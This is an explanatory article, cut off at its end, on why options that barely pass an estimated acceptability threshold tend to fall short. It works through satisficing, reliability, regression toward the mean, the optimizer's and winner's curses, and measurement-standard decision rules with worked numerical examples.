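# Why options that barely clear an estimated acceptability threshold tend to fall short

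## Satisficing, noisy estimates and regression toward the mean

Satisficing means setting a standard of acceptability and taking an option that meets it instead of searching for the best. Herbert Simon, an American economist who studied organisations, proposed it in the 1950s as a more realistic picture of decision-making than the maximising agent of economic theory. The chooser usually has only an estimate of an option's quality, such as an exam score, a surveyor's valuation or a profit forecast, although accounts of satisficing often assume that the chooser can tell whether an option meets the standard. Estimates contain error, so a rule that accepts whatever looks good enough will accept some options that are not. Those that only just passed are the most likely to fall short, because of a statistical effect called regression toward the mean.

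### Simon's rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that standard theory required a rational chooser to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently, and often know the probability of each outcome. He saw no evidence that people make these computations in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they simplify, for example by treating each pay-off as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Psychologists already called the boundary between the two the aspiration level.

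Simon's example was a man selling a house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. One objection is that this rule doesn't distinguish between an offer of $16,000 and a better one of $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before the next one comes, so he takes the first satisfactory offer.

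The word "satisficing" came a year later. As Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, point out, Simon left the model unnamed in 1955 and introduced the term in a follow-up article of 1956, which showed how an organism with very limited mental powers could keep itself alive by such a rule. They reduce the basic model to a short procedure:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an alternative meets or exceeds it, and take that one.
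3. If nothing qualifies within a fixed period, adjust the level and go back to searching.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described the same basic rule, in which a chooser who finds an alternative that meets the aspiration level stops searching and takes it.

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon calculated the best stopping point for the house seller. The best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by holding out and setting later acceptance prices optimally. But calculating it requires nearly complete information about the probability of every offer in every later period. A seller without that information can instead start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

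There is some evidence that people behave this way. Artinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which participants had to infer each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers. A satisficing model described their behaviour best. They worked through the options one by one and stopped at the first that exceeded their aspiration level.

The trouble with barely passing options arises in the second step, with the level held still. A chooser who examines options in random order and takes the first whose estimate is high enough is a first-acceptable satisficer. (A least-effort satisficer, who takes the cheapest passing option, has a further problem of its own.)

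### The threshold and the cutoff

Simon's house seller knows what each offer is worth, because an offer of $16,000 is worth $16,000. In many later models of search, the chooser also sees the value of each alternative directly as it comes up.

A buyer wants a house worth at least $15,000 and has a surveyor's valuation of exactly that, but the house might really be worth $14,000 or $16,000. Simon's general version of the satisficing rule would protect her, because it accepts an alternative only when all of its possible outcomes are satisfactory. Simon could therefore say that a successful search assures a satisfactory outcome. But if the surveyor's error can be of any size, no valuation rules out a bad house, and a buyer who insisted on certainty would never buy. Most people in her position just compare the valuation with their minimum and give up the guarantee.

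The word "threshold" can refer to two different values. The *acceptability threshold*, t, is the true value that an option must reach to be acceptable. The *cutoff* is the estimated value that an option must reach for the chooser to take it. A naive satisficer sets the cutoff equal to t, although other cutoffs are possible. Setting them equal would be harmless with perfect information.

The usual way to describe imperfect information is to treat an estimate as a sum of two parts:

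X = V + error

V is the *true value*, what the option is really worth, and X is the *estimate* that the chooser sees. Psychologists have long used this model for tests. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* describes an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error score. In an exam, for example, a student's true value is the average mark she would get over a great many equivalent papers. Her mark on one paper also depends on which questions came up, how she slept, and the examiner's mood.

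Random terms also appear in formal models of satisficing, where they can represent something different. In *A simple satisficing model*, Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) imagine a visitor to a new city who takes the first restaurant that is good enough on menu, distance from the hotel, renown and service. They add a random term to both the value of each alternative and the visitor's threshold. These terms represent what the researcher cannot observe about the visitor, whereas the error in X is the visitor's own mistake about the restaurant.

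*Noise* is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true value, so strong and weak students are equally prone to good and bad days. Its standard deviation, e, measures its typical size. The *option distribution* is the spread of true values across all the options, with mean m and standard deviation s. If a class's true marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and luck on the day has a standard deviation of 6, then m is 60, s is 8 and e is 6.

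Because noise and true value are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The marks on the paper therefore have a variance of 64 + 36 = 100, and a standard deviation of 10. *Reliability*, r, is the share of this variance that comes from true differences:

r = s²/(s² + e²)

The exam's reliability, r, is 64/100, or 0.64. A tape measure used on adults has a reliability close to 1, and a coin toss used to measure intelligence has a reliability of 0. Reliability depends on both the test and the group taking it. If a class whose true marks have a standard deviation of only 3 points takes the same exam, r drops to 9/45, or 0.2, because the students differ less in their true marks, even though the exam is no worse.

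The last quantity is the *threshold height*, k = (t − m)/s, which is how far the threshold is above the average option, in standard deviations of true value. If students deserve to pass when their true mark is at least 70, k is (70 − 60)/8, or 1.25. If the pass mark is below the average mark, k is negative.

### Why high scorers score lower the second time

Suppose the class sits two equivalent papers a week apart and nobody learns or forgets anything in between. If true marks and errors are both normally distributed, the students who scored 80 on the first paper will average 72.8 on the second.

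A student can score 80 with a true mark of 74 and six marks of good luck, or with a true mark of 86 and six marks of bad luck. The two kinds of luck are equally common, but in this class true marks of 74 are more than 40 times as common as true marks of 86. By the same calculation, about 93 in every 100 students who score 80 did better than they usually would. The group's average falls a week later because the students have the same ability but, on average, no longer have the good luck.

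Medical researchers see the same pattern when they follow patients over time. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* gives the example of quality-of-life scores in cell therapy trials, where each score is again a true value plus random error. It notes that patients who score high at the first assessment tend to score lower at the next, and those who score low tend to score higher. A trial that enrolled only patients with low scores could therefore show an improvement that the treatment didn't cause.

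The effect also runs backwards, since students who scored 80 on the second paper averaged 72.8 on the first. A cause that acts over time, such as complacency among the top students, would not explain this. The class as a whole does not bunch up around 60, because other students are lucky on the second paper and take the vacant places near the top. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* makes the point about reversal for measurements of gene activity, where researchers who recheck only their top-ranked genes face the same problem. The effect appears there whenever two sets of measurements correlate imperfectly, even if the errors are not normally distributed.

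Errors tend to cancel out over the whole class, or over many papers taken by one student. They do not cancel out in a group selected by its scores, however large the group is, because a high score is partly a sign of a positive error. The correlation between estimate and error is √(1 − r), which is 0.6 for the exam, though many people would guess that it is zero. *Regressive research* traces a good deal of trouble in the study of unconscious mental processes to the assumption that errors cancel out in selected groups. Researchers in that field sometimes select the participants whose scores on an awareness test suggest that they noticed nothing, and then treat the group's average score as if it were close to its true average.

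Calling a surveyor's valuations unbiased means only that if she valued the same house many times, her average would be right. It does not guarantee that the houses she values at $15,000 are worth $15,000 on average, which is what the buyer needs.

### The rule in the normal case

When true values and errors both follow the normal curve, the size of the effect has a simple formula. The average true value of the options estimated at x is

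m + r(x − m)

The student who scored 80 is 20 marks above the class average of 60. True differences account for 64% of the variation in marks, so on average 64% of her lead, or 12.8 marks, is real and the other 7.2 marks are luck. Her expected true mark is therefore 60 + 12.8 = 72.8. Her expected mark on a second paper is also 72.8, because the new errors average zero.

Another way to arrive at the formula is to treat the chooser as having two sources of information about an option. One is the estimate, with error variance e². The other is general knowledge of what such options are usually worth, which suggests the value m, with variance s². The best combination weights each source by the inverse of its variance:

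(x/e² + m/s²) / (1/e² + 1/s²)

This simplifies to m + r(x − m). The noisier the estimate x, the less weight it gets and the more the chooser should rely on the average, m. When r = 1, the estimate needs no adjustment, and when r = 0, it carries no information, so every option is worth m on average, whatever its score.

Individual options still vary around this average, with a standard deviation of s√(1 − r). For the exam, this is 8 × 0.6, or 4.8 marks, which is smaller than the original 8 because a student's mark carries information about their true mark. If the distributions are normal, this spread is the same at every value of x. A student with 80 could well have a true mark of 78 or 68.

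The formula pulls estimates toward the mean, which is not always downward. For an option estimated exactly at the threshold, the average true value lies below the threshold by

(1 − r)(t − m)

With a pass mark of 70, a student who scores exactly 70 has a true mark of 66.4 on average, which is 3.6 short. If the pass mark is 50 instead, a student who scores exactly 50 has an average true mark of 53.6, so her true mark is probably higher than her score. Options that barely pass tend to fall short only when the threshold is above the average option. This is common, since people seldom bother to search when a typical option would do, but it is an assumption about the options that can fail.

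The result also depends on which average the chooser uses. If two students each score 70, one in a class that averages 60 and the other in a class that averages 75, with the same s and e, their expected true marks are 66.4 and 71.8 respectively. The formula does not determine which group an option belongs to, so the chooser has to decide on other grounds. For example, a house that has stood unsold for a year could be grouped with all houses, with houses on the same street, or with houses that have been unsold for as long, and each group may have a different average.

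### The running example

Suppose the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise also has standard deviation 1, and the acceptability threshold is 1. Half the variance in the estimates then comes from the true values and half from the noise.

| Quantity | Exam | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true value, m | 60 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of true value, s | 8 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of noise, e | 6 | 1 |
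| Reliability, r | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Acceptability threshold, t | 70 | 1 |
| Threshold height, k | 1.25 | 1 |
| Average true value of an option estimated at t | 66.4 | 0.5 |

About 16% of the options are acceptable, since that share of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above the mean. A naive satisficer, whose cutoff is also 1, passes about 24% of the options. Estimates vary more than true values, with a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), so a cutoff of 1 is only 0.71 standard deviations above their mean.

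In the running example, an option estimated at exactly 1 is worth 0.5 on average. The true values of such options spread symmetrically around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so well over half of them lie below the threshold. Better measurement would narrow the gap between the estimate and the average true value. Reliability and the option's average worth both rise to 0.8 when e is 0.5, and both fall to 0.2 when e is 2.

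## The argument in steps: being overestimated is not the same as being unacceptable

The case for distrusting a satisficer's choices can be put as three statements:

1. Accepted estimates cluster just above the cutoff.
2. Accepted options are worth less, on average, than their estimates.
3. So accepted options are often worth less than the threshold.

Statement 1 is true of normally distributed estimates when the cutoff is above their mean, and statement 2 is almost always true. But statement 3 doesn't follow from them, because an option can be worth less than its estimate and still be good enough. Whether many accepted options fall short also depends on how high the threshold is compared with the options available.

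### Clustering above the cutoff

On a normal curve, values become rarer the further they lie above the mean, so the most common estimates above a high cutoff are those close to it. The table shows the calculation for three cutoffs, with all distances in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Cutoff above the mean | Share of options that pass | Average distance above the cutoff | Half of those that pass lie within |
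|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In the exam described earlier, marks have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Students who score at least 80 average 83.7, and half of them score below 83. If the examiners raise the threshold to 90, the students who reach it average 92.8, so a higher threshold leaves a smaller average margin above it.

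In the running example, the cutoff of 1 is closer to the mean, so the clustering is looser. Accepted options have an average estimate of 1.83, and half have estimates between 1 and 1.66. If the cutoff is below the mean, the most common accepted estimates are near the mean rather than the cutoff. Clustering can also be weaker when the distribution has heavier tails than the normal curve.

### Why accepted options are overestimated on average

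The second statement needs neither clustering nor a normal curve. Take a group of options that all have the same true value, v, and suppose the cutoff is c. The chooser accepts an option from this group when its error is at least c − v. There are two cases:

- If v is below c, an option needs a positive error to pass, so every accepted option in the group has a positive error.
- If v is at or above c, the chooser rejects only options with negative errors. The errors in the whole group average zero, so removing some of the negative ones leaves a positive average.

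The average error among accepted options is therefore above zero at every true value, so it is also above zero across all accepted options. The only exception is a cutoff so low that the chooser rejects nothing, which makes the average error exactly zero.

This applies to the accepted options as a group. If the cutoff in the running example were −1, options estimated at exactly −1 would be worth −0.5 on average, because regression toward the mean pulls low estimates upward. Options that barely passed would then tend to be better than estimated, even though accepted options as a whole would be worth 0.29 less than their estimates on average.

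*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) named the effect and defines it as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. The proof above also works for negative thresholds.

The observation dates back at least to a two-page 1974 note by Keith Brown on capital investment projects, which *The Satisficer's Curse* cites. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) summarises Brown's point that a firm selecting a few projects from many will tend to earn less from them than it projected, even if the projections are unbiased for the full set. *A Note on Bias in Capital Budgeting Introduced by Stochastic Life* (Chen and Manes, 1983) describes the mechanism Brown proposed in a later article. Firms accept some questionable projects because they overestimate them, and are more likely to reject projects they underestimate.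 The accepted projects therefore include more overestimates than the rejected ones.

### The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

Marks presents the satisficer's curse as the most general of three related effects. The other two concern people who choose the option with the highest estimate and bidders who win auctions.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, with independent, normally distributed estimates whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a chooser who takes that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures of 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten.

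A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows that the expected disappointment can't be negative, whatever the true values are. It compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chooser picked the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

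The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the chooser then picks the best one more often. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, she picks the best option 73% of the time, and her expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced that figure to an error in their simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

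A satisficer can be cursed even with a single option, because she can refuse it, whereas an optimizer with one option has no selection to make and her expected disappointment is zero. If the errors are independent, the number of options makes no difference to the average overestimation of the one the satisficer accepts. In the running example, the average is 0.92 whether she has ten houses to consider or ten thousand, provided that she finds one that passes.

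The effects are related because an optimizer also applies a cutoff, which is the highest estimate among the other options. But when errors are positively correlated, the satisficer's curse can occur without the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler imagined two options of equal value, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the optimizer tends to choose an overestimated option. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the optimizer's curse disappears. The satisficer's curse remains if her cutoff lies between the high and low estimates and she takes nothing when both options fall below it, because she then chooses an option only when both estimates are too high. This could happen to a house buyer if a surveyor overvalued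 every house on the street one week.

The winner's curse also involves competition. According to Thaler, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first discussed it in 1971, in connection with auctions of drilling rights. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company and each company has an unbiased estimate of its value. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner has often overestimated the tract's value.

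Thaler distinguishes two ways the winner can be cursed. The winning bid may exceed the value of the tract, so the company loses money, or the tract may be worth less than the company estimated, so the company is disappointed but may still profit. If we treat the price paid as the threshold, losing money corresponds to a shortfall and disappointment corresponds to overestimation.

One experiment that Thaler describes produced actual losses. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students, with each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Selecting the highest bid led to overpayment on average, even though the typical student undervalued the jar.

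The evidence from real drilling leases is less clear. In one analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, the average loss was $192,128 per lease, and only 22% were profitable. A second team analysed the same lease sales with a different discount rate and price assumptions, and concluded that the companies would have made money even if real oil prices had stayed constant. The team still found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Both analyses fit the milder form of the curse, but they differ on whether the companies lost money.

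### Overestimated but acceptable

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, draws the same distinction for a manager deciding whether to replace a company's current policy. The manager is disappointed if the new policy turns out to be worth less than its estimate. But the decision was still correct if the new policy is worth more than the current one, whose value is the threshold in this case.

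The running example shows how much these comparisons can differ. In the table, the options and noise stay the same, with a reliability of 0.5. Only the threshold changes, and the cutoff always equals it.

| | Threshold −1 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of options accepted | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| Average estimate of accepted options | 0.58 | 1.13 | 1.83 |
| Average true value of accepted options | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
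| Average overestimation | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Average true value minus threshold | 1.29 | 0.56 | −0.08 |

Accepted options are overestimated in all three columns, but their average true value is below the threshold only when the threshold is 1. When the threshold is −1, about 93% of accepted options are acceptable, compared with 84% if the chooser picked at random. So the noisy estimates help her, even though they are too high on average for the options she accepts.

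The amount of overestimation is also a poor guide to whether an option is good enough. Suppose an optimizer takes the highest of ten estimates in the running example. That estimate averages 2.18 and the option's value averages 1.09, so she overestimates it by 1.09 on average. This is more than the satisficer's 0.92, yet only the optimizer's option is worth more than 1 on average.

Rasmusen reports a case of overestimated projects that were still worthwhile on average. An internal World Bank study compared staff forecasts of project returns with later estimates of the actual returns. The average forecast rose from 17% in 1968 to 29% in 1980. The later estimates averaged 16%, well below most of the forecasts but well above the cost of capital.

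Selection may not have caused the whole gap. Rasmusen mentions that an executive who favoured more lending may have driven the rise in the forecasts. He also passes on a suggestion by the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees that staff check projects more carefully when the estimated return is close to the required one, say 10%. If a project is clearly going to pass, they have little reason to hunt for errors that make it look too good. This would inflate the average forecast without letting many bad projects through, because the largest errors would rarely change the decision. Noise would also be smaller near the threshold than elsewhere, contrary to the simple model.

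### Where the threshold lies

The missing premise is that the threshold is high compared with the options on offer. For normal distributions, a short calculation shows how this matters. Let g be the average distance of accepted estimates above the cutoff, so that their average estimate is t + g. The regression formula then gives their average true value:

m + r(t + g − m) = t + rg − (1 − r)(t − m)

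The term rg is the part of the margin that is real. The term (1 − r)(t − m) is the gap from the previous section, by which an option estimated exactly at the threshold falls short on average. The average accepted option is below the threshold when the gap is larger than the real part of the margin:

(1 − r)(t − m) > rg

In the running example, g is 0.83, so the real part of the margin is 0.42. The gap is 0.5, which leaves the average accepted option 0.08 below the threshold. Similarly, in the exam with a pass mark of 70, students who pass have an average mark of 75.3 but an average true mark of 69.8.

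When accepted estimates cluster close to the cutoff, g is small and does little to offset the gap. But clustering can't produce a gap by itself. If the threshold equals the mean, the gap is zero, and any margin leaves the average accepted option above the threshold. If the threshold is below the mean, the gap is negative, which puts the average accepted option even further above the threshold.

With the running example's options and noise, the average accepted option falls below the threshold when t is above about 0.87. Because individual options vary, 0.87 doesn't separate safe thresholds from unsafe ones. When t is 0, the average accepted option is comfortably above the threshold, but a quarter of accepted options are below it.

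Rasmusen offers a reason to expect high thresholds in business. A company's current policy is usually better than a random new one, because the company chose it after investigating several. Or companies may start with random policies, but only the companies with good policies survive. In either case, a new policy has to beat one that is already better than the average new policy.

Other thresholds are low. If nearly all the restaurants in a city are safe, a visitor who only wants to avoid getting ill can accept a noisy recommendation without much worry.

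Rasmusen adds that the manager must know the value of the current policy. If the manager had only a noisy estimate of it, as with the new policy, that estimate would also need correcting, and there would be no reason to be especially sceptical of the new policy. This matters whenever "good enough" means "better than what I have". A seller who needs $15,000 to repay a loan knows her threshold exactly, but an employee who wants a better job may be unsure how good her present one is.

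### Unbiased estimates and the options nobody chose

Unbiased valuations can still mislead a buyer on average because, as with the exam marks, the errors cancel out over all the options but not over a selected group. In the running example, the accepted 24% of options are worth 0.92 less than their estimates on average, and the rejected 76% are worth 0.29 more. Weighted by their shares, these averages cancel exactly, but the buyer gets only the accepted options.

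She is also unlikely to learn about the houses she rejected. Rasmusen notes that a company never discovers the true value of a project it turns down. A manager can therefore look back only at accepted projects, and will see that their forecasts were too high on average, even if the forecasters were unbiased.

The same puzzle troubles people who know statistics. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, drew a comment from a reader who had thought that the effect violated the tower property, a basic theorem that averaging the averages of separate groups, with the right weights, gives the overall average. The reader resolved the puzzle by noticing that the choice depends on the estimates. Errors in the estimates therefore affect which option the chooser takes, so she can't treat her choice as fixed in advance.

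The post also stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. The option with the highest estimate may still be an optimizer's best choice, even though she should expect it to be worth less than estimated. For a satisficer, however, correcting an estimate can push an option below the threshold and change her decision. The objection would succeed if her estimates were already calibrated, so that options estimated at x were worth x on average.

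People often explain disappointing results by blaming the forecasters. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at large American companies in which 80% thought revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. Of all respondents, 37% thought the overestimates were intentional, and 36% attributed them to inexperience. Selection could produce some of the same disappointment even if the forecasters were honest and experienced.

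Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, tried to measure how much each cause contributes to the disappointment. They studied 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects made between 2000 and 2014, each with up to 33 alternatives. Together, the selected projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. They attributed only about 24% of this overrun to systematic bias in the estimates, and the rest to selection.

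Nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so Vilkkumaa and Liesiö had to use a statistical model that handles missing outcomes. The 24% figure depends on that model. They also used simulations to show that a common shortcut, comparing estimates with outcomes only for selected projects, is likely to overstate the role of systematic bias. Their overrun figure measures how far off the estimates were, but a road that costs more than expected may still be worth building.

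## How often an option estimated exactly at the threshold falls short

Suppose a buyer wants a house worth at least $15,000, and her surveyor values one at exactly $15,000. The *at-threshold shortfall rate* is the chance that an option estimated at exactly the threshold, t, is truly worth less than t. This chance depends on how common better and worse houses are as well as on the surveyor's errors, so it need not be one half even if the surveyor is as likely to err upward as downward.

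### The general condition

Suppose the noise is symmetric, so that an error of +d is as likely as an error of −d. An option estimated at the threshold t could have a true value of t − d and an error of +d, or a true value of t + d and an error of −d. Since the two errors are equally likely, which case is more probable depends only on how common each true value is among the options. If t − d is more common than t + d, more of the options estimated at t lie d below the threshold than d above it. If this holds at every distance the noise can produce, most of the options estimated at t are below the threshold.

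The at-threshold shortfall rate is therefore above one half whenever values just below t are more common than values equally far above it. Neither the noise nor the option distribution has to be normal. For example, the condition holds if the option distribution is symmetric around a single peak below t, because t − d is then closer to the peak than t + d.

As with the two ways of scoring 80 in the exam, true marks below the pass mark of 70 are more common than true marks equally far above it. True marks of 66 are about 3.5 times as common as true marks of 74, and true marks of 62 are about 12 times as common as true marks of 78.

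If the condition holds at some distances and fails at others, each distance is weighted by the probability of an error of that size. The proof also requires the errors to be unrelated to true value. If the surveyor made larger errors on bad houses than on good ones, the two explanations could differ in probability even if the houses were equally common.

### The normal case

When true values and noise are both normal, options estimated at t have an average true value that is (1 − r)(t − m) below the threshold, and their true values vary around that average with a standard deviation of s√(1 − r). These two quantities determine exactly how often such options fall short.

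1. Dividing the gap by this standard deviation shows that the threshold is k√(1 − r) standard deviations above the average, since k = (t − m)/s.
2. The share of a normal curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The at-threshold shortfall rate is therefore

Φ(k√(1 − r))

For the exam, k is 1.25 and √(1 − r) is 0.6. Their product is 0.75, and Φ(0.75) is 0.77, so 77% of students who score exactly 70 have a true mark below 70. In the running example, k is 1 and √(1 − r) is about 0.71, which gives a rate of 76%.

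The table shows the rate for other thresholds. The last column is the base rate of unacceptable options, the share of all options below the threshold before any selection.

| Threshold height, k | Rate when r = 0.8 | Rate when r = 0.5 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 76% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 33% | 24% | 16% |

The rate is much higher for the class whose true marks have a standard deviation of only 3, where r is 0.2. If that class also averages 60, k is 3.33. A student in this class who scores 70 has a 99.9% chance of having a true mark below 70, because hardly anyone in the class has a true mark that high.

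### Very small and very large noise

As the noise vanishes, r approaches 1 and the rate approaches Φ(0), which is one half. Better estimates mean fewer mistakes overall, but the rate doesn't approach zero because it covers only options whose estimate is exactly t. If the surveyor is very accurate, a house she values at $15,000 is worth very nearly $15,000, and within such a narrow range slightly worse houses are about as common as slightly better ones. In the exam, true marks of 69.9 are only 3% more common than true marks of 70.1.

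As the noise grows, r approaches 0 and the rate approaches Φ(k), the base rate. If the estimate is almost entirely noise, the buyer's chance of getting an unacceptable house is about the same as if she had picked one at random, which is 84% in the running example.

For a given threshold height, the rate lies between one half and the base rate. If the threshold is above the average option, more noise raises the rate. An option estimated at t is still less likely to fall short than a random one, because its estimate is above average. In the running example, it falls short 76% of the time, compared with 84% for a random option.

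If the threshold is below the average option, more noise lowers the rate of falling short. Suppose 84% of the restaurants in a city are clean enough, so k is −1, and a visitor finds one with a rating exactly at her minimum. A typical restaurant would score higher, so the rating is evidence against this one. If the ratings are very accurate, there is about a 50% chance that it isn't clean enough. If they are mostly noise, she should give the rating little weight and rely on most restaurants being clean enough, which brings the chance down toward 16%.

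Noisier ratings don't help her overall. She would accept some restaurants below her minimum with noisy ratings, but none with perfect ratings. When ratings are noisy, a restaurant rated exactly at the minimum is less worrying only because its rating is weaker evidence against it.

### How often and by how much

The at-threshold shortfall rate doesn't distinguish a house worth $14,999 from one worth $9,000. The next table adds two measures of the shortfall's size, using the options and threshold of the running example with different amounts of noise. The mean gap is the average of t − V over all options estimated at t, including the acceptable ones, for which t − V is negative. The last column gives the same average for only the options that fall short.

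| Noise, e | Reliability, r | At-threshold shortfall rate | Mean gap | Average size of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 81% | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 76% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 54% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

When the noise is 0.1, 54% of options estimated at the threshold fall short, by about 0.08 on average. The mean gap across all options estimated at the threshold is only 0.01, because the acceptable ones offset most of the shortfall. Reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes the percentage that fall short, but it makes their average shortfall about 10 times smaller and the mean gap about 100 times smaller.

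Which of these numbers matters depends on how gains and shortfalls affect the buyer. Suppose she chose $15,000 because it is a round number, and she gains as much from an extra $100 of value as she loses from a missing $100. The mean gap is then the right measure, and it is small enough to ignore if the surveyor is accurate. If she doesn't benefit from extra value and her loss grows with the size of the shortfall, the right measure is the shortfall rate multiplied by the average size of a shortfall. With noise of 0.1, this is 0.045, more than four times the mean gap.

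A legal limit is different because compliance may depend only on which side of it the true value is on. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the example of a rule that industrial waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. Water with 10.01 nanograms breaks the rule and water with 9.99 complies, although the effect on a river would be almost the same. If a factory pays the same fine for any breach, its fines depend only on how often it breaks the rule. A more accurate instrument would leave fewer samples in doubt, but a sample that measured exactly 10 would still have a roughly even chance of being over the limit.

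A small shortfall is serious when the consequences change abruptly at the threshold. Suppose engineers require a bridge to bear 40 tonnes because 40-tonne lorries will cross it. A bridge that can bear only 39.9 tonnes might then collapse. But if they require 40 tonnes because the heaviest lorry weighs 20 and they want a wide safety margin, a shortfall of 0.1 tonnes hardly matters.

For many everyday limits, though, a tiny shortfall makes little practical difference. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), the United Kingdom Accreditation Service's guidance for testing laboratories, uses the example of a jar that must contain at least 250 grams of marmalade. A shopper wouldn't notice if the jar were a tenth of a gram short.

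### The 50% figure in measurement science

The OIML guide reproduces JCGM 106, a document by a joint committee of international measurement organisations on checking products against specified limits. Under a rule it calls simple acceptance, an inspector accepts any item whose measured value is within the limits, as a naive satisficer would. According to the guide, the chance of a wrong decision under this rule can be as high as 50% if the measured value is very close to a limit. UKAS gives the same figure for measurements at the limit, and adds that the risk may be higher when there is both an upper and a lower limit.

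The running example has only one limit, yet its rate of 76% is well above 50%, because the 50% figure depends on an assumption about what the inspector knew beforehand. That figure applies when the item's possible true values are spread symmetrically around the measured value. The guide justifies the symmetry by assuming that the inspector's prior information is so "meagre" that practically everything she knows about the item comes from the measurement. In the notation used here, that means s is much larger than e, so r is close to 1 and the rate is close to one half.

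An appendix to the guide covers the case in which the inspector knows something about the item before measuring it. Its formula for the best estimate is a weighted average of the measured value and the general average, the same one that produces regression toward the mean. When the inspector uses this formula, the chance that an item measured exactly at a single limit is unacceptable is no longer capped at 50%. It can be higher or lower, depending on how good such items usually are.

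One of the guide's examples shows how 50% can be too high. A factory makes resistors that must have a resistance between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms. True resistances average 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12, and about 90% of the resistors meet the specification. The factory's meter has an error with a standard deviation of 0.04, so r is 0.9.

By the guide's formula, a resistor that measures exactly 1,500.2 ohms has an expected true resistance of 1,500.18 ohms, which is inside the upper limit. There is about a 30% chance that its true resistance is outside the limits. Most of the factory's resistors are good, so this is like having a threshold below the average option.

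The guide's other factory example gives a similar answer. The company makes ball bearings whose unwanted sideways motion must be less than 2 micrometres, and about 96% of them meet this requirement. The distribution of true values is skewed, so the normal formula doesn't apply. A direct calculation from the guide's figures gives a 27% chance that a bearing measured at exactly 2 micrometres is unacceptable.

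An inspector who receives a single sample from a stranger may have no production record. If the sample measures exactly at the threshold, 50% is then a reasonable default for the chance that it falls short. The true chance could be higher, because most samples of that kind might be bad without her knowing it. If she has a record, she can use it to turn the measured value into a calibrated estimate. In the normal case, an item whose calibrated estimate is exactly t falls short half the time, whatever the values of k and r.

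UKAS also notes that the 50% risk may apply to only a small proportion of passing measurements if the instrument is precise compared with the permitted range. Options fall short less often as their estimates rise above the threshold. In the running example, the rate is 76% at an estimate of 1 and 64% at an estimate of 1.5, so the share of all accepted options that fall short is lower than the rate at the threshold.

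### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Research on manufacturing has also produced a figure of one half, but for a different question. Companies often approve a production process only if its process capability index reaches a fixed level, such as 1.33. An index of 1.33 means that the average output is four standard deviations inside the nearest specification limit. Engineers estimate the index from a sample, commonly of 20 to 50 parts, so the estimate contains error.

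Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved that a process whose true score is exactly at the threshold passes with a probability that approaches one half as the sample grows. Larger samples bring the estimates closer to the threshold, but about half still fall below it. The proof excludes processes perfectly centred between two specification limits. The score is based on whichever limit appears closer, and when the true distances are equal, sampling error tends to make the smaller estimated distance too small.

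This result applies to an option *truly* at the threshold, whereas the at-threshold shortfall rate applies to one *estimated* to be at the threshold. The table compares the two probabilities.

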